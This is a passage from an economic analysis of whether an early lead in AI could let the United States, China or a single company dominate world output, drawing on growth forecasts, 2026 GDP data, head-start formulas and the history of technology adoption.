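| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | TFP | 0.25–0.6 points | 3–6% |
| IMF | World GDP | 0.5 points | 5% |
| OECD | Labour productivity, highly exposed countries | 0.4–1.3 points | 4–14% |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 0.5–1.3 points | 5–14% |

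The highest of these figures is almost twenty times the lowest. But even if one country gained 14 per cent and its rivals gained nothing, that would not close the current gap between the two largest economies on either measure of GDP.

### What experts expect from much better AI

Most of these calculations concern AI that helps with some tasks, so they cannot show what economists think AGI would do. Karger and colleagues asked about that directly. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with a proven record of accuracy and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project.

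All respondents first forecast American growth without any assumption about AI. The median in each group was 2.5 per cent a year, slightly higher than the 2.0 per cent in the medium run and 1.7 per cent in the long run that official and private forecasters typically expect. AI may not explain all of the difference.

They then made forecasts for three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today, so the rapid scenario is close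 to AGI with capable robots.

If the rapid scenario came true, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 per cent, and the experts as a whole expected about 4 per cent. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall. Few of them thought the scenario impossible, and the average economist gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid progress. But they expected slow adoption, an ageing population, government policy and infrastructure shortages to keep growth close to its historical range.

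Korinek and Suh's model, by contrast, gives growth of 18 per cent a year once machines can do everything. The rapid scenario falls slightly short of full automation, and the remaining human tasks could slow growth a great deal. But 3.5 per cent, about the US growth rate after the Second World War, is a strikingly low forecast for an economy with such capable machines.

### How much depends on which AI the forecaster has in mind?

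Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about AI. Acemoglu's estimate, the lowest in the table, assumes that AI can do 4.6 per cent of all work and saves 14.4 per cent of the cost. If both figures were 50 per cent, his formula would give a productivity gain of 25 per cent over ten years, or about 2.3 per cent a year, which is higher than all the other estimates.

The formula counts the savings from doing today's work more cheaply, which are not enough to bring growth to 20 per cent a year. It leaves out the feedback loops that could produce explosive growth. Whether those loops would operate in a real economy is a separate question from how soon AI will be able to do the work.

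Karger and colleagues tried to measure whether experts' growth forecasts differ more because they expect different progress in AI or because they expect different economic effects from the same AI. They found that most of the disagreement about long-run growth was about the effects. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued instead that economists and AI researchers disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. On this evidence, many economists would still reject explosive growth if they accepted the AI researchers' timelines.

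A ten-year economic forecast depends on when advanced AI arrives, and some AI forecasters have recently moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Everyone who worked on the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. In a debate later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. Erdil still considers explosive growth plausible, and in an earlier paper with Besiroglu put the chance of it by 2100 at about 50 per cent, provided that AI can broadly replace human labour.

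A forecast for 2026 to 2036 would have to cover eight or more years of AI that outperforms experts if the AI Futures Project's dates are right, but probably none if Erdil's are. The estimates in the table assume a decade without such AI, so they cannot be evidence against the prediction that it will arrive next year.

### The American economy in 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles the American accounts. Output rose by about 1.1 per cent between the second quarter and the third, and the annual rate is what growth would be if that pace lasted a whole year.

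One fast quarter is weak evidence of a trend. The US economy grew at a 4.3 per cent pace in the third quarter of 2026, after 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, 2.5 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2 per cent in the second (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Together, these figures imply growth of about 2.3 per cent over the year to the third quarter, below the average of 3.1 per cent since 1947 reported in *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, reports an early estimate of 2.9 per cent for the fourth quarter.

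The figures also change after publication. BEA first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 per cent. Its successive estimates for the first quarter, listed in *GDP Price Index* (2026), were 2.0, 1.6, 2.1 and 2.5 per cent. These revisions are as large as most of the effects economists are trying to attribute to AI.

Investment in AI has been growing fast. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports that spending rose at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent on information-processing equipment and 9.6 per cent on software, while housing investment fell. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment had contributed about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026).

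Much of the equipment comes from abroad, however, and GDP counts only what a country produces. Suppose an American company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan. Statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $100 million for imports, so American GDP does not change. If the company also pays an American builder $20 million to put up a hall for the servers, GDP rises by $20 million.

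Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports a calculation by analysts at the Russian firm Euler that imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 percentage points from third-quarter American growth. Semiconductors, computers, components and telecommunications equipment made up 28 per cent of all American imports. Some buyers were hurrying to beat a 15 per cent tariff on polysilicon products due in December. The national accounts add a matching amount to investment for the imported equipment, so the article is wrong to conclude that AI investment is holding American growth back.

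Slok's figure and Euler's cover different things, so subtracting one from the other would be unwise. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) makes the comparison using only official data. In the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. Most of the 4.3 per cent growth therefore came from other sources, especially consumer spending and other investment.

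### A building boom is not yet a rise in productivity

A better measure of the boom's effect compares the economy with what it would have been without the boom. Jason Furman, a former chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, made this comparison in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), using the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy. The country now spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. Furman counted only the spending above its earlier trend. This excess had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and he assumed that 75 per cent of it went on imports. Imports make up about 90 per cent of spending on computers but only 10 per cent of spending on construction.

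In the simulation, the data centres raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent. The effect doubled to 0.6 per cent after adding the rise in AI companies' share prices, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend. Averaged over the period since the building boom began in mid-2024, that is between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

The simulation depends on how the Federal Reserve reacts. The economy was already close to full employment, so extra demand from data centres raises interest rates, which discourages other investment. Private investment other than data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Including data centres, the total is less than a fifth of GDP. The current boom is much larger than past building booms, but the country as a whole is investing far less than the 56 per cent of income in Korinek and Suh's model.

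A building boom also cannot raise the growth rate for long by itself. Construction adds to GDP growth when it rises from one year to the next. If companies keep building at the same pace, the level of GDP stays higher but growth returns to normal. In Furman's simulation, spending that settles at 1.6 per cent of GDP above trend leaves GDP only 0.45 per cent higher at the end of 2028.

If the boom ended, imports would fall along with investment. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) argues that the direct effect on GDP would be close to zero, and that a fall in share prices would do more damage. It cites an estimate by the economists Bigot and Espic that higher share prices accounted for half of the growth in American consumption in 2025. In Furman's model, growth is about half a percentage point lower in the first year after the boom and a quarter of a point lower in the second.

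A lasting change would have to come from productivity. Georgieva likewise distinguishes the present boom, which raises demand mainly in the United States and the Asian countries that supply the hardware, from the main benefit, which would be a later increase in what the economy can produce.

US output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1 per cent over the full year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the rate at which rich countries have improved since the Industrial Revolution. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a faster annual rate of 3.6 per cent for the third quarter, although the rise in manufacturing was only 0.3 per cent. Quarterly productivity, however, is even more erratic than quarterly GDP.

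Productivity has grown faster in recent years, but AI is probably not the main reason. The improvement largely began before generative AI spread, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on work from June. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Furman sees possible signs of a small productivity increase from AI, but calls them debatable.

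Carollo and colleagues nevertheless think that large and persistent effects are likely. They note that AI is already speeding up research, and give the resolution of the famous Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics as an example. Such a proof adds almost nothing to GDP when it appears. Productivity data reflect how businesses use AI, so they would show little change even if AI had become extremely capable in the past few months. The data do show that the American economy has not yet begun to accelerate.

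### How far are today's growth rates from a change at the top?

The United States is growing faster than Europe but more slowly than China and the world as a whole. If AI were already causing national economies to diverge, the United States should be outgrowing most of the world. The table uses the IMF's October forecasts, as reported by Fortune. Its last column shows how much each economy would grow or shrink relative to the American one if these rates lasted for ten years, ignoring changes in prices and exchange rates.

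| Economy | Growth in 2026 | Differential from the US | Relative size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3% | – | – |
| China | 4.5% | +2.2 points | +24% |
| Euro area | 1.1% | −1.2 points | −11% |
| World | 3.1% | +0.8 points | +8% |

The IMF weights countries by purchasing power parity (PPP) when it calculates world growth. On that basis, the US share of world output would fall from 14.6 to about 13.5 per cent over the decade. China's growth is also slowing, from 5 per cent in 2025.

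The IMF reported in October that world growth was concentrated in 32 countries, but this is weak evidence of a lasting divergence between economies. AI may contribute to the concentration, since the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. But growth also becomes concentrated in fewer countries when other economies stop growing, and oil prices have risen by almost 41 per cent this year. The concentration should partly reverse when oil shipments resume. The IMF expects the economies of the Middle East and Central Asia to shrink in 2026 and then grow by 6.3 per cent in 2027. Growth in developing and emerging economies as a group should recover from 3.7 to 4.4 per cent.

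For a different economy to become the largest within ten years, growth rates would have to differ much more. Suppose one country speeds up while the other keeps growing at the IMF's rate for 2026.

| Change within ten years | Growth required | Differential required | Differential now |
|---|---|---|---|
| China passes the US (market rates) | China: 6.6% a year | China ahead by 4.3 points | China ahead by 2.2 points |
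| The US passes China (PPP) | US: 7.8% a year | US ahead by 3.3 points | China ahead by 2.2 points |

China would need about twice its present advantage in growth. The United States would have to turn a deficit of 2.2 points into a lead of 3.3, a swing of 5.5 points. The highest published estimates of AI's contribution to growth are 1.3 points a year. If the United States gained all of that and China gained nothing, American growth would be 3.6 per cent, still below China's 4.5. The 3.5 to 4 per cent growth that experts expect if AI comes to surpass people at most tasks is also below China's rate. If China alone gained the extra 1.3 points, it would pass the United States at market rates in about 12 years instead of 19.

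Neither case requires explosive growth, though. The United States would regain first place at PPP if it grew by 8 per cent a year for a decade and China's growth did not speed up. In the simple task model with an elasticity of 0.5, growing that fast requires automating about 4 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, roughly four times the historical pace.

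## Would a head start in AI become a larger economic lead?

If AI raised growth by the same number of percentage points in every country, the ranking of economies would change no faster than it does today. If growth rose by 15 points everywhere, for example, it would reach 17.3 per cent a year in the United States and 19.5 per cent in China. China would then need about 22 years to catch up at market exchange rates, slightly longer than at today's growth rates. If AI instead multiplied growth rates, it would speed up changes already under way. With growth five times as fast in both countries, China would catch up in four to five years. AI would change which countries are gaining on others only if it reached some countries earlier or helped them more.

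### What a delay does

Consider two countries that grow at the same rate until AI arrives. AI then raises the leader's growth by an amount b, and raises the follower's by the same amount D years later. During those D years the leader grows faster than the follower by b a year, so the ratio of its output to the follower's rises by a factor of

**e^(b × D)**

After that, both countries grow equally fast, so the ratio stays at its new level. Here e is about 2.718, the base for continuously compounded growth, and b is a decimal, so 20 percentage points is 0.2. With a three-year delay, 5 points of extra growth multiplies the leader's size relative to the follower by 1.16, and 20 points multiplies it by 1.8.

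The table gives the factor for several cases. Its last two columns show how long a head start would have to be for the two largest economies to switch ranks. In the bottom row, the follower's output does not grow until its own boom begins.

| Extra growth from AI | 1-year head start | 2-year head start | 3-year head start | Needed for the US to pass China (PPP) | Needed for China to pass the US (market rates) |
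|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 6.2 years | 8.3 years |
| 20 points | 1.22 | 1.49 | 1.82 | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |
| Output doubles every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 months | 7 months |

These figures don't include China's current growth advantage over the United States of about 2 percentage points, which would slowly reduce an American lead. Even so, the size of the boost matters as much as the length of the delay. With 5 extra points of growth, only a very long head start would change which economy is largest, while a few months would be enough if output doubled every year.

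Binder argues that if economies double every year, a two-year head start would give a country four times its rival's production. That is correct once both economies are doubling every year, but the gap would take a long time to grow that large. On Binder's figures for the build-out, electricity supply first doubles in 4.3 years, then in 1.9 and then in 1.5. A country that began two years early would have less than 40 per cent more electricity than its rival when the rival started. Nearly eight years after the first country began, it would have about 2.4 times as much.

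The gap in this example keeps widening after the follower starts because growth keeps accelerating. When two economies follow the same path some years apart, the ratio between them depends on how much the leader has grown over the length of the delay. That ratio stays constant if growth is steady but rises if growth is accelerating, because the leader then grows by a larger percentage in each successive two-year period.

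The lead from a head start can disappear when growth slows. Suppose people still do some of the work, so automation can raise output only 3.3-fold. A leader with 20 extra points of growth would reach that ceiling after six years. A follower that started three years later would reach it in the ninth year, returning the two economies to their original relative size. With such a head start, the United States would pass China at PPP in the second year and fall behind again in the eighth. A delay changes the ranking permanently only if the boost to growth lasts, or if the leader uses its temporary advantage to do something the follower cannot undo.

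The boost might also be larger in the country that gets it later. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the Chinese and American economies and finds that the United States keeps its lead while AI serves as a tool for workers. Once AI agents produce things independently, output depends more on how many agents a country has and how capable they are, and China narrows the gap and might overtake the United States. This result mostly reflects the simulation's assumptions about each country, but the formula can also include unequal boosts. If the leader gained 20 points for three years before the follower began to gain 25, the follower would make up the lost ground in 12 years.

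### Years ahead and distance ahead

Being "ahead in AI" can mean several things. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the capability gap, which is the difference between two countries' AI at one moment, from the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. A third quantity, catch-up time, is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped.

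How far a follower is behind can differ greatly from how long it would take to catch up if the leader stopped. In Gan's illustrative calibration, the follower is six months behind and at first gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas. It slows down as the gap closes because it has less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The delay D in the formula above is the time between one economy speeding up and the other doing so, which could be longer or shorter than the gap between their best AI models.

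With a six-month delay, 20 percentage points of extra annual growth would make the leader only about 10 per cent larger relative to the follower, which would not change the order at the top. If output doubled every year, the leader would gain 41 per cent on the follower. That would be enough for the United States to pass China at PPP, but not quite enough for China to pass the United States at market rates.

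People can easily confuse a lead in time with a lead in distance. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a technological lead of four months to three years might give one group a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning the ability to dominate the world. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws a central part of that argument. He compares the leader and the follower to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

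Kokotajlo mistakenly treated a growing stock of secret ideas as a growing lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a leader needs ten times as many secrets to stay the same number of years ahead. When nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which its rivals can also use, its stock of secret ideas grows slightly but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

For national economies, this means that assuming a constant delay already favors the leader. The delay, D, stays constant if each country relies on its own discoveries, but the faster followers copy the leader, the smaller it becomes.

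### When a lead feeds on itself

Forethought considers a case in which the larger economy gains even if AI arrives everywhere on the same day. It assumes that a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so an economy twice the size grows twice as fast. Output then follows the equation

**Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)**

Y0 is output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and the constant k is how much each unit of output adds to the growth rate, so the initial growth rate is k × Y0. As t increases, the bottom of the fraction shrinks towards zero and output rises ever faster.

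If two economies produce 30 and 20 trillion dollars and both have a k of 0.001, the larger initially grows by 3 per cent a year and the smaller by 2 per cent.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3% | 20 | 2% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 43 | 4.3% | 25 | 2.5% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 75 | 7.5% | 33 | 3.3% | 2.25 |
| 25 | 120 | 12% | 40 | 4% | 3 |
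| 30 | 300 | 30% | 50 | 5% | 6 |

The ratio doubles from 1.5 to 3 in the first 25 years and doubles again in the next five. The equation gives infinite output for the larger economy shortly after year 33, so something outside the model would have to limit its growth before then.

The two economies in the table follow the same growth path. The smaller one takes 16.7 years to grow from 20 to 30, and it stays 16.7 years behind throughout. The ratio of their sizes rises only because growth speeds up, so each economy grows by a larger proportion in 16.7 years. Forethought gives a similar example with a leader 50 per cent larger than its rival, which is a 14-year lead at 3 per cent growth. If output eventually doubled every two years, the same 14-year lead would amount to seven doublings. The leader would then be 128 times as large as its rival and produce over 99 per cent of their combined output.

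The argument is weakest where it converts a difference in size into a delay. It implies that a country with two-thirds of the leader's output would reach each stage of AI-driven growth 14 years after the leader. China's economy is about two-thirds the size of America's at market rates, but in Gan's scenario the follower is only six months behind in AI. With that delay, and output doubling every two years, the leader's output would rise from 1.5 times the follower's to about 1.8 times, rather than 128 times.

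Full automation does not by itself make large economies grow faster than small ones. In the simplest model of an automated economy, growth depends on the share of output that the country reinvests and on how much each unit of capital produces. If these were the same in both countries, a fully automated Belgium would grow as fast as a fully automated United States. A larger economy would grow faster if it improved its technology faster, through more research or more practice at making things, and if those improvements didn't spread to other countries.

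Some evidence from prehistory suggests that size can have this effect. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) proposed the same equation for population. Until recently, better technology mainly allowed the land to support more people, and more people had more ideas, so larger populations should have grown faster. At the end of the ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated several groups that had similar technology. When contact resumed around 1500, the larger territories mostly had higher population densities.

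| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 |

The regions' levels of technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, the people of mainland Australia lived by hunting and gathering, and the Tasmanians could no longer make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size had made no difference, the chance of all five regions falling in this order would have been 1 in 120.

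Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. Kremer's equation also predicts far too few people in the Americas, about 0.06 per square kilometre. But the result is hard to apply to modern countries mainly because these regions had almost no contact for more than 11,000 years. Ancient Britain is a better comparison. It fell behind the continent after losing its land bridge around 5500 BC, and then immigrants brought farming and later metalworking. Kremer treats the world as a single unit in most of the analysis because technology spreads through this kind of contact.

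### Why the threshold is half of world output

Countries that trade share the benefits of size. Forethought accepts that the size of the trading bloc is therefore what matters, and that this prevents the United States from outgrowing the rest of the world from its present position. Suppose the United States produces 25 units and trades with nobody, while all other countries together produce 75 and trade freely with one another. If growth rates are proportional to size and the bloc starts at 3 per cent a year, the United States starts at 1 per cent. After 25 years the bloc produces 300 units and the United States 33, so the American share has fallen from 25 to 10 per cent.

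By contrast, a country or bloc with more than half of world output could stop trading with the others and still grow faster than they do, so it could refuse any deal that would remove this advantage. A country with a quarter of world output could not use the threat of ending trade in this way. Forethought doubts that the United States could raise its share from a quarter to a half through bargaining, and points out that a century of trade has not had that effect.

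A head start could raise a country's share of world output above half, but it would have to be longer than the head starts that change the ranking of the largest economies. To go from 25.5 per cent of world output to half, the United States would need to nearly triple its output relative to the rest of the world's. By the delay formula, that would take a head start of more than five years with 20 percentage points of extra annual growth, or about a year and a half if American output doubled every year. At PPP, where China has the largest share, China would need about seven years in the first case and two in the second. The leader would need that head start over every other country, including its closest partners.

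Forethought suggests that the United States and its allies, counted as the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia, already produce slightly over 50 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity (PPP), the IMF (2026) puts the share of all 43 advanced economies at only 39.4 per cent in 2025. PPP is arguably the better measure for a bloc that plans to supply itself, because its power to buy from outsiders would matter little. Neither measure shows how much of a bloc's output is goods such as machine tools and how much is services such as haircuts, and an automated economy would need far more of the former.

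Earlier accelerations in growth also suggest that whole regions gain more than single countries. Robin Hanson's 2008 post *History of Transition Inequality* estimates how much the first farmers and the first industrial societies gained over others. In Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers contributed between 20 and 50 per cent of the later population, and the rest came from locals who adopted farming. Western Europe had about 18 per cent of the world's people in 1500, and starting the Industrial Revolution increased its relative number of descendants less than 2.5-fold.

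In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson offers several reasons why first movers have gained less in each new era. The economy now doubles in fewer generations. Ideas can spread without one group replacing another, and groups that depend on each other find it harder to displace each other. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained on outsiders.

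Counting descendants is a poor way to measure output, and Hanson acknowledges that Western Europe gained more in GDP. The trend also rests on very few cases. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson (2011) describes a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that the first movers in AI would quickly control a much larger share than the first farmers or industrialists did. The audience ended up almost evenly divided. The point about Britain is the most useful here because it agrees with the trade objection that when a country depends on its neighbours, its growth tends to raise theirs.

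### Could the United States reach 70 per cent?

Forethought got its figure of 70 per cent by applying Britain's eightfold rise to the ratio between American output and the rest of the world's. With the IMF's figures for 2026, the same calculation gives the United States 73 per cent of world output at market rates and 58 per cent at PPP. It gives China about 62 per cent at market rates and 67 per cent at PPP. An eightfold rise would therefore give either country more than half of world output on either measure.

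Britain's eightfold gain took about four centuries. With 20 extra percentage points of growth a year, a country would need a head start of more than ten years to gain as much, or three years if its output doubled every year. Whether a lead in AI would produce a gain that large depends on how long the lead would last, which can't be inferred from Britain's history.

Britain also got ahead differently from the economy in Forethought's equation. In *British Economic Growth and Development*, Broadberry estimates that British GDP per head grew by only 0.48 per cent a year between 1700 and 1870, and attributes the country's rise mainly to having few periods of decline. By the late nineteenth century other countries were imitating Britain, and by the start of the twentieth the United States had higher income per head. Britain was a technological leader whose share of the world economy grew for a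 long time, but its lead did not keep growing.

The United States could therefore reach a majority share if its boom is fast enough and other countries' booms start late enough. The 70 per cent figure is little further evidence for this, because it rests on an assumption about the size of the very gain it is meant to predict.

### What would it cost to leave the others behind?

A country with more than half of world output would still depend on foreign suppliers. Making advanced chips, for instance, involves essential steps in many countries. Forethought imagines the United States having to rediscover everything that the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking equipment before it could make more chips. It concludes that a sudden end to trade is unlikely, but that a country might accept the losses if fast growth would quickly make up for them.

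In Forethought's example, output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level after trade stops, so the leader keeps its majority. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, while one that grew 20 per cent a year would need six years. Forethought also describes a case in which the leader gradually replaces its foreign suppliers and its output never falls, though it grows more slowly for a time.

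The example depends on every country losing the same proportion of its output. If a leader with 55 per cent of world output lost two-thirds of its production and the others lost one-third, the leader's share would drop to 38 per cent. A country that relied on foreigners for a few irreplaceable machines could easily be in that position. Rebuilding a missing industry would also use up some of its head start, and its former suppliers could meanwhile sell to its rivals. Such delays could be decisive if the leader is only two years ahead, but they matter little if it is a decade ahead.

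Members of a bloc that excluded outsiders might also worry about being left behind later themselves. Forethought illustrates this with 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule that prevents anyone from outgrowing the others.

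Forethought thinks fear of such a precedent might not deter them. The members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises not to split. It finds two other possibilities more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, because no smaller group inside it would have a similar reason to leave. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

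The argument about governments is strong, but it applies only to a country with a majority of world output by itself. The bloc that Forethought describes reaches half of world output only by including the allies, and the United States already produces nearly half of the bloc's output. A short American head start in AI would raise that share to a majority. The allies would then have helped to exclude the rest of the world and would depend on American goodwill to avoid being excluded too. Forethought still considers such a bloc the most likely way for a group of countries to outgrow the world, since the United States and its allies already restrict exports of AI chips.

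### Could unclaimed resources make a lead permanent?

A temporary lead would last longer if the leader used it to take something that others could not get later. Forethought mainly considers the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. It imagines a country that produces 90 per cent of world output because its technology is far ahead. Eventually technology approaches its limits, the leader's growth slows and other countries catch up technologically. But if the leader has by then taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, their economies can still remain small.

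In this example the country takes resources only in proportion to its existing share of output, so space only preserves the dominance it already has. Forethought also considers a race in which the first to arrive takes nearly everything, so that a country with 60 per cent of world output might end up with more than 90 per cent of the resources. It finds this plausible but leaves the question open. Other countries would have good reason to resist, unless the leader could convince them that it would respect their independence.

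People would probably not need energy from space for some time. They use less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches Earth, so their energy use could double 12 times before it matched that supply. This would take 12 years at one doubling a year, or nearly half a century at 20 per cent annual growth. A country would have to stay ahead for much of that period or start claiming resources in space long before it needed them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, although a sufficiently powerful country might ignore it.

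### What if the leader is a company?

A company could try to outgrow the world without a country's help. It would be better coordinated than a national economy, where rival firms sell to foreigners whether or not this suits the government. Forethought describes how a company might first gain a monopoly on the most advanced AI by automating its own research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all cognitive work but would still need factories, machines and power stations.

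Forethought roughly estimates that the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, or four times world output. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a competitor develops equally good AI. The company would have to double its capital about once a month to match the rest of the world in that time, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Forethought expects capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, and at that rate the company would need more than eight and a half years.

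Forethought later revised this argument in the company's favour, so that the nine months begin after a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves its own software. By then the company would have much better AI and more experience with robots, so its capital might double faster. Forethought still thinks the company is unlikely to succeed, partly because a government would have strong security reasons to stop it from gaining so much industrial power. Even if no government intervened, the company would have only until a competitor's AI caught up.

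## How quickly would other countries adopt the same technology?

A head start in AI enlarges a country's share of the world economy only until other countries use the same technology as productively. Catching up can take a long time even when everyone knows how the technology works. Economists distinguish between the adoption lag, which is how many years later one country starts using a technology than another, and intensity of use, which is how widely people and firms use it once it has arrived. For example, a country might build its first power station only five years after its neighbour and still have villages without electricity fifty years later.

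### Two centuries of adoption

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) measures how long 25 major technologies took to arrive in 139 countries and how widely they were used after that. The oldest is the mule spindle, a cotton-spinning technology from 1779, and the newest is the internet, which the paper dates to 1983.

For each technology, they plot a country's use relative to its GDP, on a logarithmic scale, against time. The curve climbs steeply at first and then levels off. They assume that it has the same shape everywhere, so countries can differ in only two ways. A curve further to the right means the country adopted the technology later, and one that levels off lower means the country uses it less intensively. The shape also lets them estimate when adoption began in countries without early records, since a curve that is still steep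 must have started recently.

The assumption of a common shape held in 94 per cent of the cases tested. About a third of the estimates still had to be discarded, some because they were imprecise and others because they implied that a country had adopted a technology well before it was invented.

On average, a technology took 42 years from its invention to reach a country. Spindles took 130 years and the internet took 6. The average country used a technology 47 per cent as intensively as a group of 17 rich countries. Comin and Mestieri call this group Western, although it includes Japan. The table gives typical values calculated from their fitted trends.

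| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Difference | Intensity elsewhere (West = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 42 years | 55 |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 14 years | 37 |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 3 years | 24 |

New technologies now reach most countries at nearly the same time, but poorer countries use them far less than rich ones do. The trend in how intensively countries use new technologies explains about a tenth of the variation outside the West, so it is only a rough guide to any single technology.

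Western income per head was 1.9 times the level elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their adoption trends into a growth model, the gap widened almost threefold, about three-quarters of the actual increase. They then ran the model again with differences in how intensively countries used technology held at their pre-industrial level. In this second run, the gap widened by 16 per cent by 1900 instead of 32, so late arrival accounts for about half of the nineteenth-century divergence. By 2000, relative incomes had almost returned to their 1820 level because adoption lags shrank during the twentieth century.

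Poor countries may use less technology partly because people with low incomes buy less of it, for example fewer cars. Comin and Mestieri's main estimates assume that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income. When they let demand rise faster than income, they found nearly the same decline in relative intensity. They do not try to explain what caused the decline.

In their model, the same lag could also matter more when growth is faster. Before the Industrial Revolution, when the most advanced economies grew by 0.2 per cent a year, a country 42 years behind had an income only about 8 per cent lower than theirs. At 2 per cent growth, the same lag makes the leader 2.3 times as rich. At 20 per cent, a lag of a little over four years would produce the same gap.

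### Why poor countries could automate later

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, uses this history to estimate what AI might do to poor countries. In the model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine can do it more cheaply than a person. The cost of machines falls at the same rate everywhere, but machines start out more expensive relative to labour in poor countries. A country's lag is then

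**lag = years in which machine costs halve × log2(cost disadvantage)**

A poor country's cost disadvantage is the ratio of the cost of machine work to the cost of human work there, divided by the same ratio in the leading country. If the disadvantage is tenfold and machine costs halve every three years, firms in the poor country will face the leading country's current ratio in about ten years, because a tenfold fall takes a little over three halvings.

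Latham-Proença gives four reasons to expect poor countries to adopt AI later. Much of their output comes from physical work such as farming and mining, which AI will probably automate later than office work. Machines are expensive, and poor countries pay higher interest rates and often lack the foreign currency to import them. Automation also saves less where wages are low. A robot that costs $50,000 a year is worth using if it replaces a worker who costs $65,000 in Seattle, but not one who costs $2,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi. Finally, machines need reliable electricity, data, engineers, and managers who can reorganise a firm around them.

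The formula assumes that every country has the same mix of tasks, so it ignores differences in the kind of work people do. Comparing wages also overstates the cost disadvantage, because a Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth as much as one in Seattle but also processes fewer accounts in a year.

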